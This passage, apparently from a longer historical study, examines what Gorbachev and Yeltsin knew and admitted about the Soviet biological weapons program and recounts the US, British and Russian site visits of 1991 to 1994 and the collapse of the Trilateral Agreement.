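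In the rest of the reply, Moscow said it was considering a law that would make breaches of the treaty a crime. On a plain reading, the law would have covered work that Zaikov himself supervised. Moscow also offered to let Americans visit any biological facility named in Baker's paper, and to have American scientists work there, starting that year. The final version added a proposal for joint research on defense against biological weapons.

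These offers led, after long negotiation, to the visits of January 1991, but they were less generous than they sounded. The Americans could ask to see only the places they had already named, and Soviet officials could guess that most of those names came from Pasechnik.

No Soviet official involved in the reply has come closer to a confession than Shevardnadze, who alluded to the episode in his memoirs without describing it. He wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and that "lying is always unproductive".

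### What Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg writes that the Politburo papers prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about an illegal offensive program. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role unclear before May 15, 1990, but treats Zaikov's letter as proof that Gorbachev knew some of the details from then on.

Gorbachev's knowledge of the program after that date is hard to dispute. He had asked for an account of it and received one that mentioned twelve agents and the means of using them. When he spoke to Thatcher three weeks later and to Baker the following March, he knew that the charge was at least partly true.

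The best evidence for the earlier years is the Politburo's discussion of November 1986, when its members set a timetable for destroying a stockpile. Gorbachev led the Politburo and could hardly have been unaware of the stockpile, which was itself a breach of the treaty. Leitenberg therefore seems right that Gorbachev knew of a violation well before Pasechnik defected. Zaikov's letter leaves it unclear how much Gorbachev knew about the research. He may have asked for the letter because he knew little, or because Baker was arriving the next day and he wanted something in writing.

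Leitenberg's slides name only four men who "know everything": Yazov, Zaikov, Kryuchkov and Gorbachev. Even Shevardnadze had to seek more information to deal with Baker. But Leitenberg also writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the rest of the Politburo. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "know everything" means that the four were officially allowed to know everything. Gorbachev still depended on the people who ran the program to tell him the truth.

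Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised Gorbachev it would shut the program down and never did, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a report of a 2009 talk by Hoffman. The repeated extensions after 1986 fit this explanation. But the aide had reason to protect Gorbachev's reputation, and the explanation accounts for Gorbachev's inaction better than for his denials. If Gorbachev believed that the program was closing, he could have told Thatcher in private that his predecessors had broken the treaty and that he was putting it right.

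Hoffman lists other possible reasons. Gorbachev may have thought the people behind the program too strong to confront, especially as his power declined after 1989. He cared more about nuclear weapons. He may have feared what an admission would do to his image as a reformer, or wanted to keep something in reserve against the missile defense system the Americans were planning.

Leitenberg emphasizes Gorbachev's weakness. During the months of the protests, Gorbachev was coping with the end of the Warsaw Pact, German reunification, food shortages, the Baltic republics' demands for independence and Boris Yeltsin's rise, and by late 1990 he had turned to the hardliners for support. This helps explain why he didn't confront the generals in 1990 and 1991, but not why he let them miss their deadlines in 1987 and 1988, when he was much stronger and was overruling them on nuclear missiles. The most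 likely reasons seem to be that the issue was a low priority for him in the earlier years and that he feared embarrassment in the later ones. Hoffman still calls Gorbachev's failure to act a puzzle.

### Yeltsin's admissions

Yeltsin had less to protect because, as president of Russia, he could blame the Soviet government. He began to receive information about the program before that government ceased to exist. At the end of 1991 the Americans gave his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum, and Leitenberg says one of Yeltsin's deputies also sent him a good report.

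On December 2, 1991, Alexei Yablokov, Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, wrote to Yeltsin about pensions for families harmed by the Sverdlovsk outbreak. To qualify, the families needed proof of a link to military activity. The KGB had said that the necessary documents had been destroyed under a government resolution of December 4, 1990. Yablokov took this, along with other facts, as a sign that the Defense Ministry's compound had caused the disease.

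The timing of the resolution is suspicious because it came seven months after the joint protest and a few weeks before the first foreign visits. But governments destroy records for many reasons, and the absence of these files does not show what happened. Some KGB records must also have survived, because the Russian government later used them to draw up its list of the dead.

In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted military work caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. He abandoned the official story that tainted meat was to blame, which Moscow had defended for twelve years. He did not say what the military compound had been making, how the spores had escaped or who had ordered the deception. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, which gave him a better chance than most politicians to know the truth and a reason to present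 it as something the KGB had only later admitted.

In January 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly acknowledged that the program had existed, and he privately told the British and American governments that Soviet officials had lied to them. Kalinin and General Valentin Yevstigneev, one of the military officers in charge, advised him to continue the program.

On February 28 he set up a commission on the subject under another general, Anatoly Kuntsevich, and on April 11 he issued the decree that ended the program and committed Russia to the treaty. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention* lists, in translation, an April 27 *Izvestia* headline that announced the ban and added, "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived".

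The decree conceded that there had been a violation, since it forbade it, but it wasn't evidence that anyone had obeyed. Yeltsin promised to dismiss Kalinin, Yevstigneev, Kuntsevich and Petrov but never did, even though one of them was the man he had chosen to oversee the end of the program. Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Yeltsin tried to shut the program down and was "subverted by his own generals". Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin was either never serious or completely incompetent. Yeltsin later complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he couldn't find out what was going on, which supports Hoffman's view. However, he had the power to replace those officials and didn't.

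Russia's declaration to the United Nations that year was meant to supply the details. On Form F, the part of the yearly declarations that covers past programs, each country is supposed to summarize its work since 1946 and state whether this included production, testing, weaponization and stockpiling. Leitenberg calls the 1992 declaration a debacle. More than twenty years later, he wrote that Russia had still not given an account of the Soviet offensive program that met the requirements. The declaration put a past program on the international record, but outsiders still depended on defectors for most of what they knew about that program.

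By Leitenberg's account, Russia admitted in the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992 that the Soviet Union had committed a violation and that "experimental" production lines had existed until March 1992. The word "experimental" made the plants sound small, which is hard to reconcile with the large factories that Biopreparat kept ready for wartime. The March date was a more serious concession, because it meant that Shevardnadze's assurance of August 1990 had been false and that the program had continued for about three months under Yeltsin. It also conveniently placed the program's end just before Yeltsin's decree, although London and Washington had told Moscow in August 1992 that parts of the program were still running.

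### How much the admissions prove

A government's admission about its predecessor is usually weaker evidence than an admission about itself. Yeltsin gained from exposing Soviet lies, and he wanted Western help. He also had the CIA's memorandum before he spoke. If he relied on it, his admission partly repeated the American accusation and could not count as separate confirmation of Pasechnik's claims. His generals could have confirmed the claims independently, but they were advising him to carry on.

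But Yeltsin also had Russian sources, and he was accusing an army he now commanded and whose support he needed. He gained nothing by admitting that the violation had outlasted the Soviet Union. His admission is therefore strong evidence that the program existed and broke the treaty. It is much weaker evidence of how large the program was and when it stopped, because he depended for those details on officials who had reason to play them down.

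Outsiders could not compare his statements with what the governments had told each other. In January 1993 a member of Parliament asked for the text of the British and American letter to Yeltsin about continuing work. Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the exchanges of the past two years had been confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them (Hansard, 1993).

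After Vladimir Putin became president, Zilinskas writes, senior Russian officials took back the admission and again described the Soviet program as strictly defensive and legal. In 1990, however, Zaikov had written to Gorbachev, who knew about the secret program, that the Defense Ministry had the means to use its twelve agents.

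## Site visits, 1991 to 1994

Between January 1991 and January 1994, American and British teams visited seven Soviet or Russian biological sites, two of them twice. All seven belonged to Biopreparat or the Agriculture Ministry, because the Defense Ministry never let the teams into its institutes. In return, Soviet and Russian delegations visited seven American sites and one British site. The Western visitors were convinced they had seen parts of a weapons program, but they found no weapon or other evidence that would have persuaded a skeptic.

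The teams' reports were still classified in 2002, and most public knowledge of the visits comes from four participants. David Kelly of Porton Down went on all of them. In January 1991, Christopher Davis led the British side, US Army medical researcher Frank Malinoski was on the American side, and Ken Alibek was the Soviet host. Alibek's account agrees with the others on many points, which is valuable because the other three worked for the governments making the accusation. But some of the visitors came to a reunion at his house in Virginia in 1998, a year before his book appeared, so he may have learned some details from them.

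### Choosing the first four sites

Mikhail Gorbachev's 1990 invitation came without conditions, according to Kelly. Diplomats then bargained over how long the visits would last, what counted as a site, what the visitors could record and how many could come. By late 1990 the Soviet negotiators were also asking for return visits. Malinoski recalls in *Frank Malinoski*, an interview for the PBS series *Frontline*, that the American team flew to London in mid-December expecting to be in Moscow a day or two later. A Soviet delegation stonewalled them for two weeks, and they went home for the holidays. Kelly thinks the long negotiations gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare their cover stories.

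According to Alibek and Handelman, Biopreparat chose the sites, although Kelly attributes the choice to Pasechnik's knowledge of them. The Foreign Ministry left the decision to the program's managers, and General Valentin Yevstigneev announced that "no foreigner is getting into our military sites." Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, then offered his own organization as host and told Alibek to work out which of its roughly forty installations, in fifteen cities, it could sacrifice. Alibek ruled out the plants at Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk because their huge fermenters would give the program away. He offered Obolensk, Koltsovo, a small immunology institute south of Moscow, and Pasechnik's institute in Leningrad, which inspectors were sure to demand and which Biopreparat had already cleaned out.

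Both accounts can be true. The Americans and British wanted to see places that Pasechnik could describe, and Soviet officials had the least to lose by opening places he had already exposed. The resulting list included no large production plant. Pasechnik, the West's best source, had worked in research, so his information also led the teams to laboratories.

### Chekhov and Obolensk

Malinoski had brought vaccines, antibiotics and protective suits for the team that gathered outside the Foreign Ministry on a Monday morning in mid-January. The danger was much smaller than he supposed, because Alibek had ordered staff to disinfect Obolensk and Koltsovo thoroughly over the weekend. Alibek's main tactic was to delay the visitors. They had two days at each site, and he had told the institutes to fill as much of that time as possible with speeches, meals and alcohol.

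The first stop was the immunology institute, which Kelly places in Chekhov and Alibek in Lyubuchany. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry. The director lectured for most of the morning and then served a lavish lunch, which left a few hours for the inspection. On the second day, Alibek stopped Davis from using a pocket tape recorder, but relented after an argument. By Alibek's account, these tactics concealed very little, because the institute did mostly theoretical and defensive work and had no suspicious germs on hand.

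Obolensk was far larger. Malinoski remembered an eight-story building with three floors devoted to plague. The director, General Nikolai Urakov, told the visitors they could go wherever they liked, but anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine, and they still had two cities to visit. According to Kelly, the hosts used quarantine as a pretext to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. Alibek confirms that it was a bluff. The rule existed, but after the weekend's disinfection the visitors could have walked through safely without protective clothing.

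Davis then unfolded a map and pointed to the building with Obolensk's newest explosive test chamber. Alibek was surprised, since Pasechnik could not have known about the chamber, and assumed that the map came from satellite photographs. The guides said they had lost the key to one room. Once they had found it, they said the light bulb was out. When a colleague handed Davis a flashlight, one of the Soviet hosts grabbed it and would not let go. Davis told Frontline that the man apparently thought the flashlight was a secret sampling device.

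When Davis finally got some light, he saw a heavy steel door covered in dents and said that someone had been setting off explosives. The hosts answered that workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly. Alibek, who heard the story from the scientist involved, gives a similar account but says the dents were in the walls. Alibek was annoyed because Biopreparat had supplied a better answer, which was to admit to the explosions and say they were for defensive research.

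That answer would have been much harder to dispute. A country that wants to protect its soldiers has some reason to study how an attack would work, and the BWC allows such research. The dents were good evidence of explosive tests, and the story about the hammers was good evidence that the hosts wanted to hide them, but neither showed what the tests were for.

### Smallpox at Koltsovo

The most serious dispute arose at Vector, a virus institute in Koltsovo, Siberia. Smallpox had disappeared from nature in the 1970s, and under an arrangement with the World Health Organization only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to keep the virus. Malinoski says that people at Vector told the visitors they were working with the virus. Kelly writes that technical staff admitted this and that senior officials then contradicted them. The officials could not properly explain why smallpox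 was there, or why experiments on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and several milder relatives, were done in a chamber that could be used for explosive tests.

Davis was with a small group in Buildings 6 and 6A when his hosts mentioned cloning DNA from a variety of smallpox. He asked whether they had the virus itself, and they said no. The tour then stopped, and the group waited in a room for an hour or more while the hosts telephoned, apparently to ask their superiors what to say.

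The remark about DNA gave the officials an innocent explanation, because fragments of the virus's genes cannot infect anyone. Alibek told Orent (1999), who wrote for *The American Prospect*, that officials had invented the story about "DNA clones" in 1988 or 1989 for foreign inspectors. Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel laureate who had interviewed Pasechnik, thought the story might be true, since he would have used clones himself to reduce the risk of an outbreak. Lev Sandakhchiev, the director of Vector, insisted in 1999 that Russian scientists had not worked with the live virus until 1997. A year earlier he had written to American scientists that Vector had held the virus since 1994, when the official Russian stock moved there from Moscow. The two statements could both be true if the stock stayed sealed for three years, as a Russian colleague of his said.

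Neither statement fits what the technical staff said in January 1991. Their admission deserves more weight than the later denials, because they had nothing to gain by it and Malinoski reported it to American intelligence at the time. They may have meant only the virus's DNA. Cloned DNA would not account for the experiments in the test chamber, but those experiments might have used one of the virus's milder relatives. If the live virus was there, keeping it there broke the understanding with the WHO. Whether it also broke the BWC depended on what the scientists wanted it for.

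The visitors asked to take air samples and swabs. Alibek replied that he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country, but could ask for permission if they were willing to wait. They dropped the request. He and Sandakhchiev had worried for months that the team would bring portable equipment able to detect viral DNA, and they were relieved to see that it had none. Officials could not have retracted a positive test as they retracted their staff's statements, though the test would not have revealed the purpose of the work.

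### Leningrad and the verdicts on the trip

Pasechnik's old institute was supposed to be the easy stop, but Alibek had forgotten about a large milling machine Pasechnik had installed, which was too heavy to move. When a visitor asked what it was, the deputy director said it ground salt. Kelly reports the same answer and adds that the hosts described the institute's test chambers as equipment for agricultural projects and misrepresented its plague studies.

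Two weeks later Biopreparat claimed a qualified victory in its report to the Military-Industrial Commission, since the foreigners had seen enough to be suspicious but could prove nothing. The visitors also thought they had succeeded. According to Hoffman, they left more suspicious of a massive program than when they arrived. Malinoski was proud of the trip and believed the team had enough evidence for London and Washington to demand that the institutes close. But the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait had begun while the team was in the Soviet Union, and when he got home the Bush administration had more urgent business.

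Much of Malinoski's evidence concerned scale. He had seen fermenters a story and a half high and an empty cold room about forty feet square and two stories tall. His hosts would not explain the room's purpose, saying only that this was how they did things. He compared these facilities with the American defensive program, which used two buildings at Fort Detrick. The comparison is reasonable but has limits, because Soviet planners built many things too large, and the empty room did not show what it had been used for. Russia provided better confirmation the following year, when it acknowledged weapons research at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo in its declaration to the United Nations, as The Spectator reported.

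### The Soviet tour of the United States

For its return visit in December 1991, the Soviet side chose the former weapons centers at Fort Detrick, Dugway and Pine Bluff, and the Salk Institute's plant at Swiftwater, Pennsylvania, which made vaccines for the military. It did not ask Britain to host a visit.

Alibek and Handelman write that before the thirteen delegates left, a Soviet military intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs of suspicious structures. One structure, a round building at Fort Detrick, looked like a test chamber. Kalinin told one of the delegates to bring back evidence of American weapons no matter what he saw.

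At Fort Detrick, the Soviet visitors referred to a building that the Americans could not at first identify. It was a cone-shaped shed containing a heap of gray powder. The Americans said the powder was road salt, and Colonel Nikifor Vasiliev, who led the delegation's military contingent, tasted it and agreed. Elsewhere on the base, a Soviet officer climbed onto a laboratory bench and began pulling tiles out of the ceiling. In Leningrad, where sampling was in dispute, the Western team had also been told about salt but had no such simple way to check.

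The tour convinced Alibek that the American program was over, but Moscow claimed that the United States had only mothballed it. Kelly regards this claim as an attempt to match the West's accusation against Moscow. The partly dismantled test chambers at Fort Detrick and the working test grids at Dugway gave the claim some support, although the Americans had used the grids for defensive trials around the time of the Gulf War. Davis told Frontline that the idea of restarting the American program within months was nonsense, and the rust and dust that Alibek described support him. Still, visits to four sites could not rule out a secret program elsewhere.

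The Americans had answered questions about their old program in great detail, and Davis had hoped the Soviet side would do the same, but it did not. Kelly concluded from the year's visits that the exercise would collapse without formal rules. The teams in the Soviet Union had been unable to work with documents, argued over samples and found conversation stilted.

### The Trilateral Agreement

The rules for site visits came out of a British and American protest in August 1992 about continuing biological weapons work. Milton Leitenberg, in his slides for CISSM, attributes the information behind the protest to another defector from Pasechnik's old institute. Senior US, British and Russian officials met in Moscow on September 10 and 11 and issued a joint statement on September 14. The full text is in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992).

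The statement begins with Russia's assurances that it had ended offensive research, dismantled its "experimental" production lines and closed its test site. Russia also said it had dissolved the Defense Ministry department responsible for the program, halved the staff of its military biological programs and cut their research budget by 30 percent. These cuts were hard to check because the statement doesn't give the original numbers. They also meant that half the military staff were still at work, presumably on defense, in institutes that no foreigner had seen.

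Russia then agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time". The visitors would have "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping", which covered most of what the teams had lacked in January 1991. After the first visits in Russia, comparable visits would take place in the United States and Britain. Russia also promised to provide information about dismantlement on request, to clarify its declaration to the United Nations and to invite prominent independent scientists to help investigate disputed cases.

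The joint statement promised visits at any time, but they had to respect commercial secrets "on the basis of agreed principles", and the three governments had not yet agreed on any. Negotiators did not finish writing these principles until May 1993. The first visit took place five months later, more than a year after the joint statement.

The text is much weaker on military sites. The governments agreed only to set up working groups that would "address" visits to them, on a reciprocal basis and with respect for confidential information, although Leitenberg says in his slides that the text promised access. The groups were also to consider cooperation on defense, the conversion of weapons plants, exchanges of scientists and a confidential exchange of information about past programs. Kelly says there were to be six groups. According to Hansard, Tony Lloyd, a British Foreign Office minister,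 later told Parliament that only one had ever met, in April and September 1994. He evidently did not count the negotiators who had written the rules for visits in 1993.

Kelly writes that apart from the visits to non-military sites, none of the working groups' tasks led to anything, mainly because the governments soon became preoccupied with access to military sites.

### The inquiry in St. Petersburg

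The statement also announced that President Boris Yeltsin had ordered an investigation of Pasechnik's old institute in St. Petersburg, formerly Leningrad. Foreign experts could take part, and Russia would publish the report. A commission of senior Russian academics met there from November 18 to 21, 1992, with American and British observers.

Kelly found the inquiry strange. The observers asked the questions while the investigators looked on, and the officials from Biopreparat and the health and defense ministries stayed passive. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper at the time. The observers left frustrated by how shallow the inquiry was and by the nature of some of the work still under way.

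The commission's finding was doubtful, and it covered only the institute's work in November 1992. Western governments had publicly identified the institute two months earlier, and Biopreparat had begun clearing it out three years earlier. The August 1992 protest concerned work done earlier that year, which the institute could have stopped by November.

### The rules of May 1993

The agreement on commercial secrets that the negotiators completed by May 12, 1993 also required hosts to brief visitors on arrival about the site's current work, products and hazards. Staff who had permission to discuss past activities had to be present. In return, the visitors accepted limits on sampling and on audio and video recording. They also accepted managed access, under which a host may shield some areas or information as long as it still answers the inspectors' questions. Kelly considers these limits significant,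 and they withdrew part of the "unrestricted access" of the previous September.

Each visit was to take place at 24 hours' notice. In practice the visitors often gave notice on a Friday for the following Monday because travel was difficult, so the host had a weekend to prepare. They also had to give the host a formal "expression of concern" setting out what they suspected, both with the notice and on arrival. This was fair to an innocent site, which could collect the right records and people, but it also let a guilty site know what to hide.

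The visits were to come in rounds of four. Nobody ever settled whether Russia's total had to match the combined total of the United States and Britain or each country's total separately. Kelly thinks the arrangement would have become lopsided in any case, because Russia had so many more suspicious sites.

### Four more sites in Russia

According to Hansard, British and American officials visited Russia from October 5 to 16, 1993 and again from January 10 to 21, 1994. Lloyd refused to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but Kelly later named them. The October team went to a veterinary virus institute at Pokrov and a chemical plant at Berdsk. The January team went to a chemical plant at Omutninsk and, for the second time, to Obolensk.

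These visits came closer to weapons production than those of 1991. The slides published by CISSM list Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk among the plants that the Soviet Union had kept ready for wartime, and Omutninsk was one of the two places Alibek had most wanted to hide. Kelly says that Alibek, who had since defected, provided very useful information and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the earlier team. Stepnogorsk, the other plant Alibek had kept off the list, was by then in independent Kazakhstan and outside the agreement.

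The teams and the Russians disagreed over what counted as one site. The agreement allowed the teams to visit only four. Berdsk and Omutninsk each shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see, and at Pokrov the hosts denied any connection with a research institute that the visitors believed was linked to the site. If a site was everything inside one fence, the teams could explore the whole complex. The Russians held that a site was a single legal entity, so the building next door was a separate site, which they would open if the visitors gave up one of their remaining visits. The legal definition prevailed, and the teams never fully explored the neighboring buildings. Because Biopreparat had used civilian organizations as cover from the start, the people under inspection could use this definition to limit what the inspectors saw.

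Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk provided the strongest physical evidence of all the visits. Between them they had large-scale production in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs and space for weapons-filling lines. Their safety barriers were much stricter than their current work required. Kelly considers all of this to be evidence of activity since 1975, when the treaty came into force. An animal vaccine maker may well need big fermenters and good containment, but it is much harder to see why it would need a hardened building with room for a weapons-filling line.

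At Obolensk the team was looking mainly for change, because Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin were holding a summit that month. It found that the institute had destroyed or dismantled some of its facilities and equipment. Berdsk and Omutninsk had also converted some of their facilities to new uses. Kelly isn't sure that the agreement was the reason, since the collapse of the Russian economy had forced institutes like Obolensk to find paying work. The reason affects how far the change could be trusted, because a plant that had converted for lack of money might convert back if the money returned.

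### The return visits

Russian teams visited three American sites between February 15 and March 2, 1994, and a British one from March 22 to 25. Two of the American sites, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The third was the Agriculture Department's animal disease center on Plum Island, New York.

At Vigo the Russians found the kind of evidence that the Western teams had been looking for in Russia. The United States had built a plant there during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons with it, and the remains were still standing because demolition would have cost too much. But the equipment was falling apart and dated from the 1940s, thirty years before the treaty, and Washington had never denied the program it belonged to.

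Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm the company, although they alarmed the American drug industry for years. They were closer to surprise inspections than the visits in Russia were. The Russians gave Pfizer 48 hours' notice, more than the agreement required, but the government-run sites in Russia had clearly prepared for their visitors.

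In Britain, the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War, but had since stopped. With help from Foreign Office and Defence Ministry advisers, it handled the Russians' requests for access comfortably. Kelly, a British official and hardly neutral on this point, judged that the company had demonstrated it had never done anything the treaty forbids. Still, the case shows how managed access can work when a host has an innocent explanation and wants the visitors to believe it.

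| Site | Date | What the visitors found | What the hosts refused or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology institute, Chekhov | January 1991 | Mostly theoretical and defensive work, by Alibek's account | Delays; a dispute over a tape recorder |
| Obolensk | January 1991 | Explosive test chamber with a dented door; three floors for plague research | Plague laboratories and some test chambers, on grounds of quarantine |
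| Koltsovo | January 1991 | Test chambers; an admission of smallpox research | Samples; officials contradicted the admission |
| Pasechnik's institute, Leningrad | January 1991 | Test chambers, milling machines, plague studies | Credible explanations |
| Fort Detrick, Maryland | December 1991 | Partly dismantled test chambers; small-scale production equipment | None reported |
| Dugway, Utah | December 1991 | Working test grids; run-down laboratories | None reported |
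| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | December 1991 | Derelict filling lines; a weapons building converted to medical research | None reported |
| Salk Institute, Pennsylvania | December 1991 | Vaccine production | None reported |
| Pasechnik's institute, St. Petersburg | November 1992 | Nothing improper, according to the Russian commission; the observers disagreed | A thorough inquiry |
| Pokrov | October 1993 | Signs of weapons work since 1975 | Any link to an associated research institute |
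| Berdsk | October 1993 | Signs of weapons work since 1975; some change of use | Full access to neighboring organizations |
| Omutninsk | January 1994 | Signs of weapons work since 1975; some change of use | Full access to neighboring organizations |
| Obolensk | January 1994 | Some facilities and equipment dismantled | None reported |
| Pfizer, Vigo, Indiana | February–March 1994 | Ruins of a 1940s anthrax plant | Entry, until Gore intervened |
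| Pfizer, Groton, Connecticut | February–March 1994 | No violation reported | Entry, until Gore intervened |
| Plum Island, New York | February–March 1994 | No violation reported | None reported |
| Evans Medical, Liverpool | March 1994 | Past packaging of anthrax vaccine | None reported |

### Strong signs but no "smoking gun"

Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed what American and British intelligence believed about Soviet violations after 1975 but did not produce a "smoking gun". Under the BWC, such proof has to establish purpose. A filled bomb, a stock of germs too large for any peaceful use, or a written order would do that. By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet Union removed its bomb-filling machines and destroyed its stockpile between 1989 and 1991, so most of this evidence was probably gone before the teams could have reached it. That left the teams with buildings and equipment,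 nearly all of it dual-use.

Some of the evidence is more persuasive in combination. A large fermenter, a test chamber and a high-security laboratory each have an innocent explanation, but an institute that has all three, and whose staff lie about them, is much harder to explain. This is still an argument from probability, and a government that wanted to reject it could explain each item separately, as the Soviet hosts did.

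The visitors also relied on what they already knew. When Frontline asked Malinoski for proof that the program wasn't defensive, he began with earlier intelligence and Pasechnik's testimony and only then mentioned the size of the buildings. This was sensible, because the testimony explained the program's purpose, which could not be determined from the buildings alone. But it means the visits were not a fully independent test of the testimony. Kelly acknowledges that other intelligence and politics influenced the technical assessments. Western experts with access to the same findings still disagreed about whether the Russian program was running, dormant or beyond revival.

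Refusals of access were also poor evidence. Alibek later confirmed that the quarantine at Obolensk was a bluff, but the visitors could not have known that, and Pfizer had resisted inspection just as stubbornly for commercial reasons.

The teams learned more from people than from equipment. The most damaging admission they heard in 1991, about smallpox, came from technical staff whose superiors had to correct them. Malinoski estimated that the visitors met ten to thirty people at institutes that employed thousands. More time with ordinary employees might have produced more such admissions, and documents might have confirmed them.

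The teams also inspected the wrong part of the program. Kelly describes Biopreparat as the program's periphery, which supplied research, expertise and a respectable front, while the Defense Ministry made and stored weapons at its own sites. Any surviving filled weapons or production orders would most likely have been in the military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, which no American or British team entered.

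## Why the trilateral process collapsed

The Russian visit to Liverpool in March 1994 was the last inspection under the Trilateral Agreement. The three governments argued for two more years about the rules for visits, the history of the Soviet program and access to Russia's military institutes. By the spring of 1996 they had stopped meeting, and the military institutes were still closed to inspectors.

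### Promises and meetings, 1994 to 1996

The year had begun with a promising Russian offer. On January 14, 1994, President Bill Clinton told Boris Yeltsin in the Kremlin that American specialists believed illegal work was continuing and had handed over a report about it. The White House's *Second Expanded Bilateral Session with President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1994), a declassified record of the meeting, describes Yeltsin shaking his head vigorously and pointing to his defense minister, Pavel Grachev, who shook his head too. "There is no illegal work," Yeltsin said. Grachev then offered visits to "any other facility" to settle remaining doubts, if Russia got the same access in return. Taken literally, the offer included the institutes under his own command. Clinton welcomed it and said he would follow up.

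Suspicion had grown by the time the negotiators met that spring. Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, reports that two more defectors had left the Russian program, one in the winter of 1992 and one in the fall of 1993, and that American and British doubts again rested largely on information from insiders. In early April, American officials said publicly that an offensive program was still under way and that Yeltsin's decrees "have not filtered down to the working levels."

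The negotiators met in London from April 26 to 28. According to Kelly, whose 2002 chapter is the fullest public account of these talks, the Americans and British described their own old weapons programs in confidence, and the Russians offered nothing comparable. The negotiators also discussed the "Rules of the Road", procedures for choosing and inspecting sites. The rules limited a visit to two days and defined a site so narrowly that visitors could not see everything at one location. They also required the two sides to agree on each visit's objectives, which a reluctant host could dispute too. Kelly considered the rules the first indication of how far the Russians were willing to cooperate.

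The second meeting took place in Moscow, on October 11 and 12 according to Kelly, although a British minister later told Parliament it was in September. This time the Russians gave a presentation on their past offensive work. It fell far short of what the Americans and British expected, but Kelly doesn't say what was in it or what was missing. The agenda had grown to include funding for Biopreparat projects, the definition of a military facility, and access to the three countries' biological laboratories abroad.

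At a summit in May 1995, Russia agreed in principle to inspections of the biological facilities that its armed forces ran directly, which was the closest it came to opening them. Leitenberg writes that the visits were due in August, but they still hadn't happened when he published his paper in May 1996.

On October 15, 1995, the senior diplomats from the three sides met in London during a commemoration of the United Nations' fiftieth anniversary. They made no progress and began a new dispute over sites that had been active before 1975, when the BWC entered into force.

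According to Kelly, the last step in the process was a letter that Yevgeny Primakov, the Russian foreign minister, sent to US Secretary of State Warren Christopher in April 1996, which Washington never answered. Kelly doesn't report what Primakov wrote, so it could have been a real offer or another refusal. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM describe a different ending, in which Clinton kept raising the subject until Yeltsin told him, in effect, to stop. Both may have happened in the same year, with Yeltsin rebuffing Clinton while the State Department lost interest in writing to Primakov.

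### Obstruction by the Russian military

Leitenberg and Zilinskas blame the Russian military and a president who did not control it. In his slides for CISSM on their joint history, Leitenberg writes that the Defense Ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission ended the process between the end of 1993 and 1996. Their negotiators insisted on settling rules, procedures and lists of definitions before anyone could visit a military site. They also demanded access to the medical research units that the US Army and Navy operated overseas. The military side reversed any concession the Foreign Ministry's diplomats made in the trilateral meetings.

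This explanation fits the pattern of the talks well. Russia promised access at summits in January 1994 and May 1995, but both times officials failed to carry out the promise. It also explains the thin presentation in Moscow, since the people best able to describe the old program had run it. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997), a US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency report covering events up to late 1995, noted that "old hands" from the Soviet program were still taking part in the trilateral discussions. One of them may have been Oleg Ignatiev, who, according to Leitenberg's slides, remained in charge of biological weapons from the early 1980s on, though his employer changed several times.

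Yeltsin's role is harder to judge. The American diplomat James Goodby compared him to the Wizard of Oz and said he didn't run his own government. In 2014 Leitenberg called him "unconcerned and essentially oblivious". These accounts differ on whether he lacked control or interest, and one dismissal suggests that he could act when he wanted to. On April 7, 1994, General Anatoly Kuntsevich lost his post as head of the presidential committee meant to oversee the end of the program. Leitenberg's slides say that Yeltsin never fired Kuntsevich, but his own 1996 paper records the dismissal and adds that the reasons were partly unrelated to biological weapons. Kuntsevich's departure did not help the talks that opened in London less than three weeks later. Either Yeltsin had removed him for something other than obstructing inspections, or removing one general was not enough.

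The military's refusal also leaves unclear what it was protecting. The institutes may have housed a continuing weapons program, or they may have held only evidence of the old one, such as equipment or records that contradicted Russia's declaration to the United Nations, or legitimate defensive work that any army would prefer to keep from foreigners. Leitenberg describes a parallel in his slides that makes the innocent explanations a little more plausible. By his account, Kuntsevich and General Stanislav Petrov also resisted destroying Russia's chemical weapons, and by April 2001 Russia had destroyed none of them. Russia had admitted to possessing that stockpile, so the generals were not hiding its existence. Money was also short, and the parliament had appropriated none for the work. The same officers could have obstructed biological inspections out of habit or institutional interest as well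 as guilt.

Leitenberg's judgment has become harsher over time. In 1996 he wrote only that neither the political nor the military leadership was in "any great hurry" to get rid of what remained of the program. By 2014 he wrote that Russia had destroyed the negotiations, and in *The Unravelling* (2026) he says flatly that Russia does not care about the BWC. His 1996 judgment is the closest to what can be proved from the record of 1994 to 1996.

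### Weaknesses in the agreement

Kelly also blames Russia, but he gives more weight to how the three governments set up the process. In his view, it was too ambitious, and arguments about reciprocity and overseas sites diverted it from disarmament.

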